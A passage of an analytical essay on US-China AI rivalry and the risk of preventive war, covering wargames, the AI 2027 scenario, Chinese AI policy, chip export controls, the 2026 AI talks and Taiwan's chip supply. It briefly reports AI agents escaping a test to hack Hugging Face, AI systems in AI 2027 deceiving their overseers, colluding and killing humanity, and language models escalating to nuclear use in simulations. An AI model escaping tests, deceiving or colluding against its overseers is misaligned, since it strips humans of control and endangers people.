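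In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, China has already gained a lead in AI-enabled cyber power, which puts American players closer to the position of a state that is falling behind. Players favoured an aggressive response. The difference from Two Moonshots suggests that a rival's working weapon alarms officials more than a rival's plan to build AGI, although the two scenarios differ in other ways. An aggressive response can also stop short of bombing, such as hacking the other side's networks.

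The victim of covert sabotage would first have to work out who was responsible. In four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players' response to an attack depended on whom they held responsible. This supports the worry that anonymous sabotage would not send a clear warning. Leaders who cannot tell a Chinese operation from a runaway AI system may retaliate against the wrong one, or wait while the damage spreads.

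RAND has also played scenarios that have little to do with rivalry. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The series gives American officials practice with a range of AI emergencies, and only a few of its scenarios test whether one great power would attack another.

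Even those few don't show how Beijing might react to an American programme. In the second turn of Two Moonshots, an American company claims to have AGI, and the Chinese government would then have to decide whether to strike, steal the model, offer a deal or do nothing. But the players are American officials, so the exercise shows only how Washington might react to a Chinese programme.

### AI systems as players

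When Americans play China in a wargame, they may simply do what Americans expect of China. Organisers can instead use an AI agent, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did on 21 July 2026 in a tabletop exercise on cyber strategy for members of two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* connects the exercise with the attack on Hugging Face that month and with a speech in which Xi Jinping presented China as the leader of a new global AI order. An AI agent can play the same crisis hundreds of times, but its version of Chinese strategy comes from what people have written about China, which may include many of the assumptions that the organisers wanted to avoid.

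AI players have often escalated conflicts. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries, choosing freely from a list of actions. Discover Magazine reported that the models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Some newer and much more capable models have escalated too. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender.

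GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games with no fixed end, but became much more willing to escalate when it had a deadline. A deadline has a similar effect in the theory of preventive war. The result doesn't show that human leaders would behave the same way, but researchers who use AI models to study a race with a deadline should vary the deadline, because it may account for much of the escalation.

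Other designs have produced more peaceful games. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The organisers expected escalation because of Rivera's and Payne's results, but the two countries avoided war. They avoided it again after the organisers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players set their own goals in both rounds. For the third round, the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Such an instruction stops Red from deciding that the territory isn't worth a war, which is the easiest way to keep the peace. Telling players to win the AI race has much the same effect, because it rules out coming second and surviving, which a real government might prefer.

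*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of more than a hundred national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating groups of experts in the same crisis. The models agreed with the people on many decisions but were more aggressive on some. The simulated experts also agreed with each other too readily, while the real experts argued. This is a serious flaw for studying preventive attack, because doubters may be what stops a frightened government from attacking.

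### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story in which an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, race to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote it with four co-authors. It has no players, so the authors decide what each government does. They had run about 25 tabletop exercises beforehand, so the story is partly a product of such games and is not independent support for their results.

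The two governments consider most of the options open to rivals in an AI race:

| Date in the story | Government | What it considers | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China | Stealing OpenBrain's best model now or waiting for a better one | Waits |
| February 2027 | China | Stealing OpenBrain's new model, Agent-2 | Steals it |
| February 2027 | United States | Sabotaging DeepCent in retaliation | Launches cyberattacks, which do little damage |
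| August 2027 | China | Blockading or invading Taiwan to cut off American chips | Updates its invasion plans and quietly explores an arms-control treaty |
| August 2027 | United States | Striking Chinese data centres | Treats strikes as a contingency and keeps racing |

The theft keeps DeepCent only about two months behind, so China's leaders can still hope to catch up and have a reason to wait. That hope is one of Katzke and Futerman's three conditions for a race without a serious risk of war. The American cyberattacks fail because China has moved much of its AI work to one heavily protected site that is cut off from outside networks. If the theft had failed or the sabotage had worked, China would have been much further behind in the summer of 2027, when its hawks were already calling for action against Taiwan.

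By August, American officials in the story are asking whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberspace. The American lead measured in 2026 is also six months at the low end, but in the story AI systems already do most of OpenBrain's research.

The story then divides into two endings, and neither includes a war between the United States and China. In the Race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, a system the company's researchers suspect of working against them. Both countries build huge robot armies, until their AI systems negotiate a peace and design a joint successor to enforce it. The peace is a fraud, because the AI systems on both sides serve their own goals, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the Slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer systems, and the two countries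 agree on a treaty in 2028. China's AI secretly betrays its government as part of the bargain, and the Communist Party later loses power.

In both endings, superintelligent AI helps solve the commitment problem. The rivals can trust a treaty because AI systems help design the machinery that enforces it, which gets the story past the stage at which preventive-war theory predicts the most danger. That may be a reasonable guess, but the machinery arrives only after months in which one side could see itself losing, and the scenario simply assumes that the Chinese leadership chooses caution during those months. A reader who finds that choice implausible could keep the rest of the story and have a war start in August 2027.

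AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each only a month behind, because the race looked that close at the start of 2026. Attacking OpenBrain alone would gain China very little, since another American company could take its place within weeks. China would have to attack all three companies, which would be harder to do covertly and much harder to keep limited.

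A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has an 11% chance of happening. But readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a suspension could come about.

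Writing several scenarios partly addresses the limits of relying on one. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight. In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI and America's rivals gain, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", several countries stop developing AGI. A planner can ask whether a policy would work in all eight without having to decide which is most likely.

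### Do players behave like leaders?

Reid Pauly studied records of American crisis games from 1958 to 1972 in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). He found that the officials and strategists who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, as American presidents were in the same years. But Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon game in 1983, ended in a general nuclear war. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, took part, and according to Paul Bracken, another participant, the players followed the actual American war plans. Whether a game played by real officials ends in nuclear war can therefore depend partly on the plans and rules they are given.

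*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) had 580 players face a crisis between nuclear powers. Some learned that their own nuclear command system might have a cyber weakness, while others received a way to hack the enemy's. Players who feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though some gave more authority to local commanders or automatic systems. The greater danger came from players who trusted their hacking tool, because it encouraged them to attack the enemy's forces more aggressively.

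The experiment suggests that a state confident in its lead may be more dangerous than one that is behind and afraid, as Burdette and Demelash also suspect. It is among the best evidence available, because the organisers varied one condition at a time and ran the game often enough to compare the groups. But it doesn't settle the question, because the players feared a weakness that might matter in one crisis, not a permanent loss of power.

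Many players have never held high office, but this may matter less than critics suppose. In 2022, Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people and found that the two groups usually reacted to the same change in much the same way. Their starting points can still differ. A former missile force commander may be more cautious than a student in every version of a game, even if a new threat alarms both equally.

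The time allowed for discussion is a bigger problem. On 16 October 1962, the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike on the Soviet missiles. After several days of argument, he chose a blockade. If they had been playing a two-hour game, the organisers would have recorded a strike. RAND's players may likewise show what officials would first want to do, which is worth knowing if an intelligence explosion leaves officials no time to reconsider, but less useful if they have a month.

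None of these exercises can supply a probability of war. If six runs of a game all ended peacefully, that would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with war in up to 39% of runs of the same game. A thousand more runs would give a precise figure for the game, but the figure would still depend on the opening scenario, the list of options and the facilitator's view of what a strike would achieve. If the facilitator thinks a cyberattack on a data centre would fail, players will learn not to try it, whether or not a real attack would succeed.

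Exercises are better at finding actions and misunderstandings that planners had missed. If a committee spends most of its two hours arguing over what "AGI" means, it has found a problem that it can fix before a crisis. But even an accurate warning may change nothing. In September 1964 senior American officials played Sigma II, a war game in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up the war in the South. Within six months the United States began a sustained bombing campaign against the North, which also failed. The Japanese cabinet had ignored a similar exercise in 1941. A government might likewise attack its rival's AI programme even after a war game in which the attack failed.

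## What governments have said and done

Wargame organisers tell their players to take AGI seriously, but real leaders have to judge for themselves whether AGI is near and what it would do for the state that had it. In the theory of preventive war, whether a state that is falling behind attacks depends heavily on this judgement. Outsiders cannot observe it directly, but both governments' published plans, speeches and decisions about who may buy which chips provide some evidence of it.

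### What China's plans aim at

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan's main targets are adoption rates for AI agents and new smart devices of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with models no better than today's.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, notes that the plan never refers directly to AGI. Xi Jinping did not mention AGI either when he spoke about AI to a special study session of the Politburo in 2025. The 2017 national AI plan used the term once, in a passage about mathematical models and theories. An article in China-US Focus therefore slightly overstates the case when it claims that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept at all, but Chan's reading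 supports the general point. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government effort to win a race to AGI, and that American talk of such a race could help bring one about.

Some Chinese policy statements are hard to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which covers any model that handles many kinds of task. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It may have meant human-level machines, or only systems like ChatGPT, which had been released five months earlier. A month later, Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* that dealt mostly with computing power, training data and uses for large models. Analysts who always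 translate the term as AGI will find an AGI programme in documents about chatbots, but they might miss a real programme if they never translate it that way.

### Signs of growing interest

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* interprets the AI+ plan very differently. It traces a continuous interest in more general forms of intelligence back to the 2017 plan, and describes state institutions, elite laboratories and companies working together. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. But American companies say similar things, so these statements don't prove that Beijing runs the companies' research.

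The Chinese state could take control of its AI companies more easily than the American one could. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS study of the dangers of Chinese AI, Remler (2026) argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request from the Communist Party. If the leadership became convinced that AGI mattered more than anything else, it could quickly turn several commercial projects into a national one. Remler also notes that China's latest five-year plan puts AI first among its "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. Writers in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, have discussed what AGI might do in war. Armies consider many weapons they never build, so these articles show only that some officers are thinking about the subject.

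*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, considers four interpretations of China's policy and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. According to the report, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

China may emphasise practical use partly out of necessity. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) says that China has concentrated on spreading cheap, near-frontier models because it recognises its constraints, which are largely due to American export controls. If so, the AI+ plan reflects those constraints as well as the leaders' preferences, and a larger supply of chips might lead China to pursue AGI more directly.

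How China uses the chips it has is therefore better evidence than its plans. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably concentrate scarce chips in one or two laboratories and keep the results secret. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, which they release for anyone to download. Around the Lunar New Year of 2026, Chinese technology companies competed for chatbot users with holiday giveaways, and Tencent's chatbot alone passed 50 million daily users. Serving those users takes chips that could have gone to research. The government could have stopped this but seems to have encouraged it. So far, the evidence supports Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh's view over the Jamestown Foundation's. It is a much weaker guide to what Chinese leaders would do if an American breakthrough changed their minds.

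### Why a fast follower might leave the leader alone

A fast follower lets others find out what works, then copies it cheaply and competes on price and practical use. Suppose an American laboratory tries ten research ideas, each costing 10, and only one succeeds. The laboratory has spent 100, but a Chinese laboratory that learns which idea worked can repeat it for 10. If China bombed the American laboratory, it would risk a nuclear war and have to pay the full 100 for the next advance itself.

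Countries that are behind in AI can improve on what they copy. In testimony to a House committee, Chan described several ways Chinese laboratories have reduced their need for compute. One is to build a large model that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Another is to redesign attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of a text. Z.ai and other Chinese laboratories have adopted DeepSeek's version, and Moonshot has developed one that can handle up to a million pieces of text at once. A country that can make such improvements has some reason to think it can accept being second.

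But fast following works only if the leader's discoveries leak out and the follower has time to use them. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, Chinese companies could not train on the models' answers. If AI systems were making several years' worth of progress in a few months, a copy of a model even a few months old would be of little use. China's present strategy is therefore a good reason to expect peace while AI advances at today's pace, but not during an intelligence explosion. American measures against distillation and theft protect the American lead, but they also weaken one of China's reasons for not attacking American laboratories.

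### American chip controls since 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips, instead of staying only a couple of generations ahead as before. Three weeks later, the Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many machines for making them.

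The first rules covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, responded by cutting the link speed of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the result in China as the A800. A year later, the department stopped using link speed as a test, which brought the A800 under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power. Since then, American policy has changed direction several times:

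| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Extends the restrictions to chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with them |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 |
| July–August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue |
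| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow sales of the H200, in return for 25% |
| 2026 | Tightens the rules on compute that Chinese companies rent abroad |

By November 2026 the United States had allowed some H200 sales to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The H200 has roughly six times the processing power of the H20.

Both governments' decisions about chip sales suggest that neither expects AGI to settle the balance of power within two years. If American leaders expected that, they would hardly let China buy powerful chips in return for a quarter of the revenue. A Chinese government with the same belief would want every chip it could get, but in August 2025 Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20. American officials hoped the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while Beijing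 wanted customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. These aims make much more sense if the competition will last for decades than if it is about to end.

The controls have slowed China but not stopped it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was not money but the ban on advanced chips. But CNAS (2025) warned that China had obtained advanced chips through smuggling and that Chinese investment might eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Chan and R. David Edelman discuss China's incentive to become fully self-reliant in chips.

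Self-reliance in chips could raise or lower the risk of war over Taiwan. A China that made enough good chips at home would feel less threatened by American limits, but it would also lose less if a war destroyed the Taiwanese factories that supply the United States.

### How China has responded

China challenged the first controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In March 2023, Xi accused the United States and its allies of "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese officials generally describe the controls as an unfair attempt to hold back the country's development. They have said little in public about a decisive strategic advantage, although a government that feared a rival would gain one might not want to admit it.

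China has retaliated with export controls of its own. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, China suspended those controls for a year. Rhodium Group thinks China's hold over raw materials, magnets and batteries could seriously disrupt American AI plans.

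China can make chip controls expensive for the United States and offer its own exports in exchange for relief, which is much less risky than going to war. Japan had no comparable leverage when the United States cut off its oil in 1941. The bargaining in 2025 suggests that China's approach works, at least while both governments care more about trade than about reaching AGI first. It would work less well if the American government came to believe that a few months' lead was worth almost any economic cost.

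### What American leaders say about winning

President Trump has come closer than Xi to describing AI as a contest with a single winner. At a White House press conference in November 2026, he said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). His administration uses "SI", for superintelligence, as its name for AI in general, so he may not have meant systems far more capable than humans. The American term is now ambiguous in the same way as the Chinese term for AGI, and Chinese analysts may find it just as hard to interpret.

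The remark would be more alarming if Trump thought the United States was losing, but he told reporters that it was well ahead, with China second and nobody else close. He also said he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A leader might say this about any very valuable industry, and his government's chip sales fit that reading better than the idea that he sees AI as a final contest. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounds more worried. He calls Chinese models dangerous and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

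Remler would prefer Washington to pay less attention to its lead over China. He argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself would threaten the United States whether or not an American system was better, and that policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. This approach would give officials a clearer idea of specific dangers, but it might also give them a reason to act against a Chinese project that was still well behind.

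### A think tank's advice to prepare for strikes

Stokes, who worked on the National Security Council staff under President Obama, considers what the United States should do if it is the one falling behind. In his scenario, China makes a surprise breakthrough and either has AGI or is about to get it. He wants Washington to consider options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and air or missile strikes.

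Stokes thinks cyberattacks on AGI systems "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to quotations in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He describes missiles and bombs as the final option, with the greatest danger of escalation, but he includes preventive strikes on data centres before China finishes developing AGI. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September 2026, he added that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such action.

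He also wants the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal China's AGI. He thinks China's alleged thefts of American technology would justify this, but warns that it has been decades since American spies were organised to collect technological secrets.

Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, which weakens the case for his most extreme option. The United States could wait to see whether China managed to put its AGI to use, and would need a very good reason to risk nuclear war before then. The same doubt supports the exercise he recommends, because officials could learn from it, before a crisis, that none of the strikes would be worth the risk.

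The proposal is one researcher's advice. CNAS takes no institutional positions, and no American official is known to have adopted the proposal. Some press coverage obscured this. The TechRadar headline began "Bomb Chinese data centers", and the article claimed that Stokes considers AGI inevitable, although his report explicitly makes no judgement about whether AGI will arrive. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) described the recommendation more accurately, as a call for the United States to prepare drills.

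William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called strikes based on how China might use its data centres in future "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) used a similar phrase in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which accuses Stokes of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure.

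*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the state-run Global Times, called the proposal indistinguishable from terrorism. It presented strikes as an extension of "technology containment", part of the same campaign as export controls. It also pointed out that Kurt Campbell, one of CNAS's founders, later ran Asia policy at the White House, and warned that Stokes's ideas might become official policy in the same way. People often move between Washington think tanks and government, so Chinese planners have some reason to pay attention. But a newspaper that wants to discredit American policy has an incentive to exaggerate the importance of one report.

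TechRadar asked whether Stokes's argument would equally justify China in bombing American data centres. His reasoning doesn't depend on which country is ahead. The United States currently leads, so a Chinese strategist who accepted his reasoning would have more reason to prepare for strikes than an American one. A public debate about bombing Chinese data centres could therefore lead Beijing to hide its projects, protect them better or plan attacks of its own, even if Washington never intended to strike.

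### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, the two countries' trade negotiators also discussed AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

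At the Washington summit, the leaders agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Bessent said that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

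Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the governments can say they kept to the timetable. It is less clear whether the dialogue itself has begun. Press accounts of the summit mention no separate session between AI officials, no exchange of testing methods and no procedures for the incident channel.

The main result of Shenzhen was an understanding about weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and did not want AI to act autonomously in major military actions. These limits differ, because a drone that picks its own target would break the first but could comply with the second if a single drone attack does not count as a major action. The American military announced a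 new command for autonomous warfare in September, so it has a practical interest in which limit applies.

According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 agreement if Beijing accepts Bessent's version of it.

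Keeping humans in charge would reduce the danger that a machine's mistake starts a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders without clear limits could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. But human leaders would decide on a preventive attack on a data centre after considering the alternatives, so the understanding would do nothing to prevent it.

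The incident channel could be more useful. If American AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, since Washington would say the same if it had ordered the attack. The channel would also work only if Beijing answered. China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

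Chinese experts have also argued for cooperation. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but says that no country can manage the technology's worst risks alone. Bessent also sees shared risks, but he told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that he did not think the agreement on military decisions had anything to do with competition. The talks have therefore avoided the question of how far ahead one country may get and what it may do with its lead, the issue most likely to provoke a late attack. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

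## How conflict would change the date of transformative AI

Conflict could delay transformative AI by destroying the chips it needs, or speed it up by giving governments a reason to spend more and regulate less. The effect depends largely on the kind of conflict. Sabotage might delay one laboratory by a few months, while a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of most new AI chips for years.

### Attacks on laboratories and data centres

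Covert sabotage of one laboratory would hardly change the date of transformative AI if others were close behind. If sabotage delayed the leading laboratory by six months and the next one was a month behind, the second laboratory would reach transformative AI only a month later than the leader would have. If the leader were a single national project and its nearest rival were seven months behind, transformative AI would arrive the full six months later. The victim could recover fairly quickly because its chips would still work, so a long delay would require both governments to keep sabotaging every large project.

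Missiles would also destroy chips and buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Chips are quicker to replace, because chipmakers' quarterly sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if strikes destroyed half the world's AI computing power, factories could make up the loss in about five months. The owners would still need buildings and electricity for the new chips, and those would probably take longer to replace.

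If a conflict reduced the supply of computing power, a government could protect its best AI laboratories by giving them other companies' chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading laboratories used only a minority of the world's AI compute. Ordinary customers would bear most of the loss if the government reassigned chips in this way.

American companies have more data centres to lose, but they could buy new chips as long as Taiwan kept making them. A war would end China's licensed purchases of American chips, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough good ones, so China would probably take longer to recover if both countries lost the same share of their compute. A Chinese strike that went unanswered would narrow the gap only until American companies had rebuilt.

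### How far AI depends on Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's (Taipei Times, 2026). Figures for Taiwan's share vary because they cover different chips, and the higher ones are the relevant ones for AI. Fortune (2023) put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips of all kinds at about 92%. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) gave Taiwan 66% of advanced chipmaking capacity, but included manufacturing processes that date from the mid-2010s.

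TSMC is spending $265 billion on ten chip plants and other facilities in Arizona. Even when they are finished, about 70% of TSMC's capacity for the newest chips will still be in Taiwan, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026). In October 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company would build 13 advanced plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. Taiwan's economics minister thinks the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026)).

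The Arizona plants do not yet make the United States independent, because an AI chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports that TSMC sends every chip it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. No American plant makes or packages high-bandwidth memory either. The dates below come from that article and from Wei's presentation to investors.

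| Plant | Work | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona plant | Processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell | Already running |
| TSMC, second Arizona plant | More advanced processors | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Early 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Packaging of high-bandwidth memory | Second half of 2028 |
| TSMC, Arizona packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Before 2029 |

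Processors would be the easiest part to replace in a war. Intel and Samsung brought newest-generation chips to market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output, so a government could divert production from phones and laptops. But those companies used over 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which leaves little to divert. Intel packages its own chips in New Mexico and could take on some of the work.

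### What a war over Taiwan would destroy

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, according to World Journal's *台海若戰 全球經損逾10兆美元*. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, South Korea's by 23%, China's by 11% and America's by 6.6%. World output would fall by more than 8%, according to a study described in CNA's *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026). Raymond Greene, the head of the American mission in Taipei, said that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War (Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026)), though his position gives him an obvious interest in emphasising the cost.

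Even a short war could badly damage the chip industry. A Taiwanese researcher cited by Tom's Hardware thinks one missile on the Hsinchu science park, where TSMC has six major plants, could cut world output by 6% to 10%. Bloomberg's economists doubt the plants could escape damage, because so many military targets are nearby.

Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an online forum, cites one report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world processor output would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 15-year figure is hard to believe now that Intel and Samsung sell comparable processors, but 20 months may be too short for packaging and memory.

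Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could stop chip production without destroying anything, and output could recover soon after shipping resumed. In 2023, Fortune quoted a Rhodium Group estimate that a blockade would cost $2 trillion. The forum essay adds that China might use a blockade to bargain for better access to Taiwanese chips or looser American export controls. If Washington agreed, Chinese AI might progress faster after the crisis than before it.

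### Would China welcome the loss of Taiwan's chips?

Many analysts have thought that Taiwan's chips protect it from attack, because China would not want to destroy something it needs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls have weakened this protection. If China cannot buy the best chips anyway, a war that stopped their production would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. They think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, so a Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI would have a reason to act before then.

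By the logic of preventive war, building chip plants in Arizona could increase the danger of a Chinese attack on Taiwan until the plants are ready. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that joint investment in AI chips could instead strengthen Taiwan's protection by tying American interests more closely to the island. The investment might therefore make the United States more willing to fight for Taiwan while also giving China a reason to attack sooner.

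Losing Taiwan's chips would hurt China as well as the United States. China gets access to Taiwanese chips through smuggling, renting compute abroad and licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, which began after Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote. War would probably end all three. On Bloomberg's figures, China's economy would also shrink by considerably more than the American one, leaving less money for AI.

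American companies would also keep the chips they already had. Suppose they own 10 million advanced chips and Chinese companies own 2 million when Taiwan's output stops. China's own factories make the equivalent of 1 million in the first year and raise output by half each year after that. Chinese companies would need about four years to catch up, even if American companies got no new chips. American packaging plants should be operating long before then.

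A late attack on Taiwan would do even less to stop an intelligence explosion, because the chips running it would already be in American data centres. To slow American AI this way, China would have to attack some years earlier, when its leaders would have less reason to believe that superintelligence was near. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves think politics will matter most in any Chinese decision about Taiwan, and note that Beijing may consider talk of AGI overblown. The prospect of slowing American AI is more likely to add to China's other reasons for war than to cause a war by itself.

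### How long would the delay be?

Better methods would continue to improve AI even if laboratories got no more chips. Researchers combine processing power and improvements in methods in a measure called effective compute. If new methods let a laboratory train an equally good model with a third of the processing power, its effective compute has tripled.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, and cites a 2024 estimate that algorithms improve 2-fold to 6-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three other estimates of algorithmic improvement, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. If compute grows 5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold in a normal year.

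Suppose a war stops the growth of training compute for two years while algorithms improve as usual. Effective compute then grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At the normal rate it would take log 9 ÷ log 15, or about 0.8 years, to grow that much. Two years of war would therefore bring 0.8 years of progress, a delay of about 1.2 years. The result does not depend heavily on the speed of algorithmic progress:

| Algorithms improve each year | Normal growth in effective compute | Normal years of progress in the two years | Delay in years |
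|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 1.05 | 0.95 |

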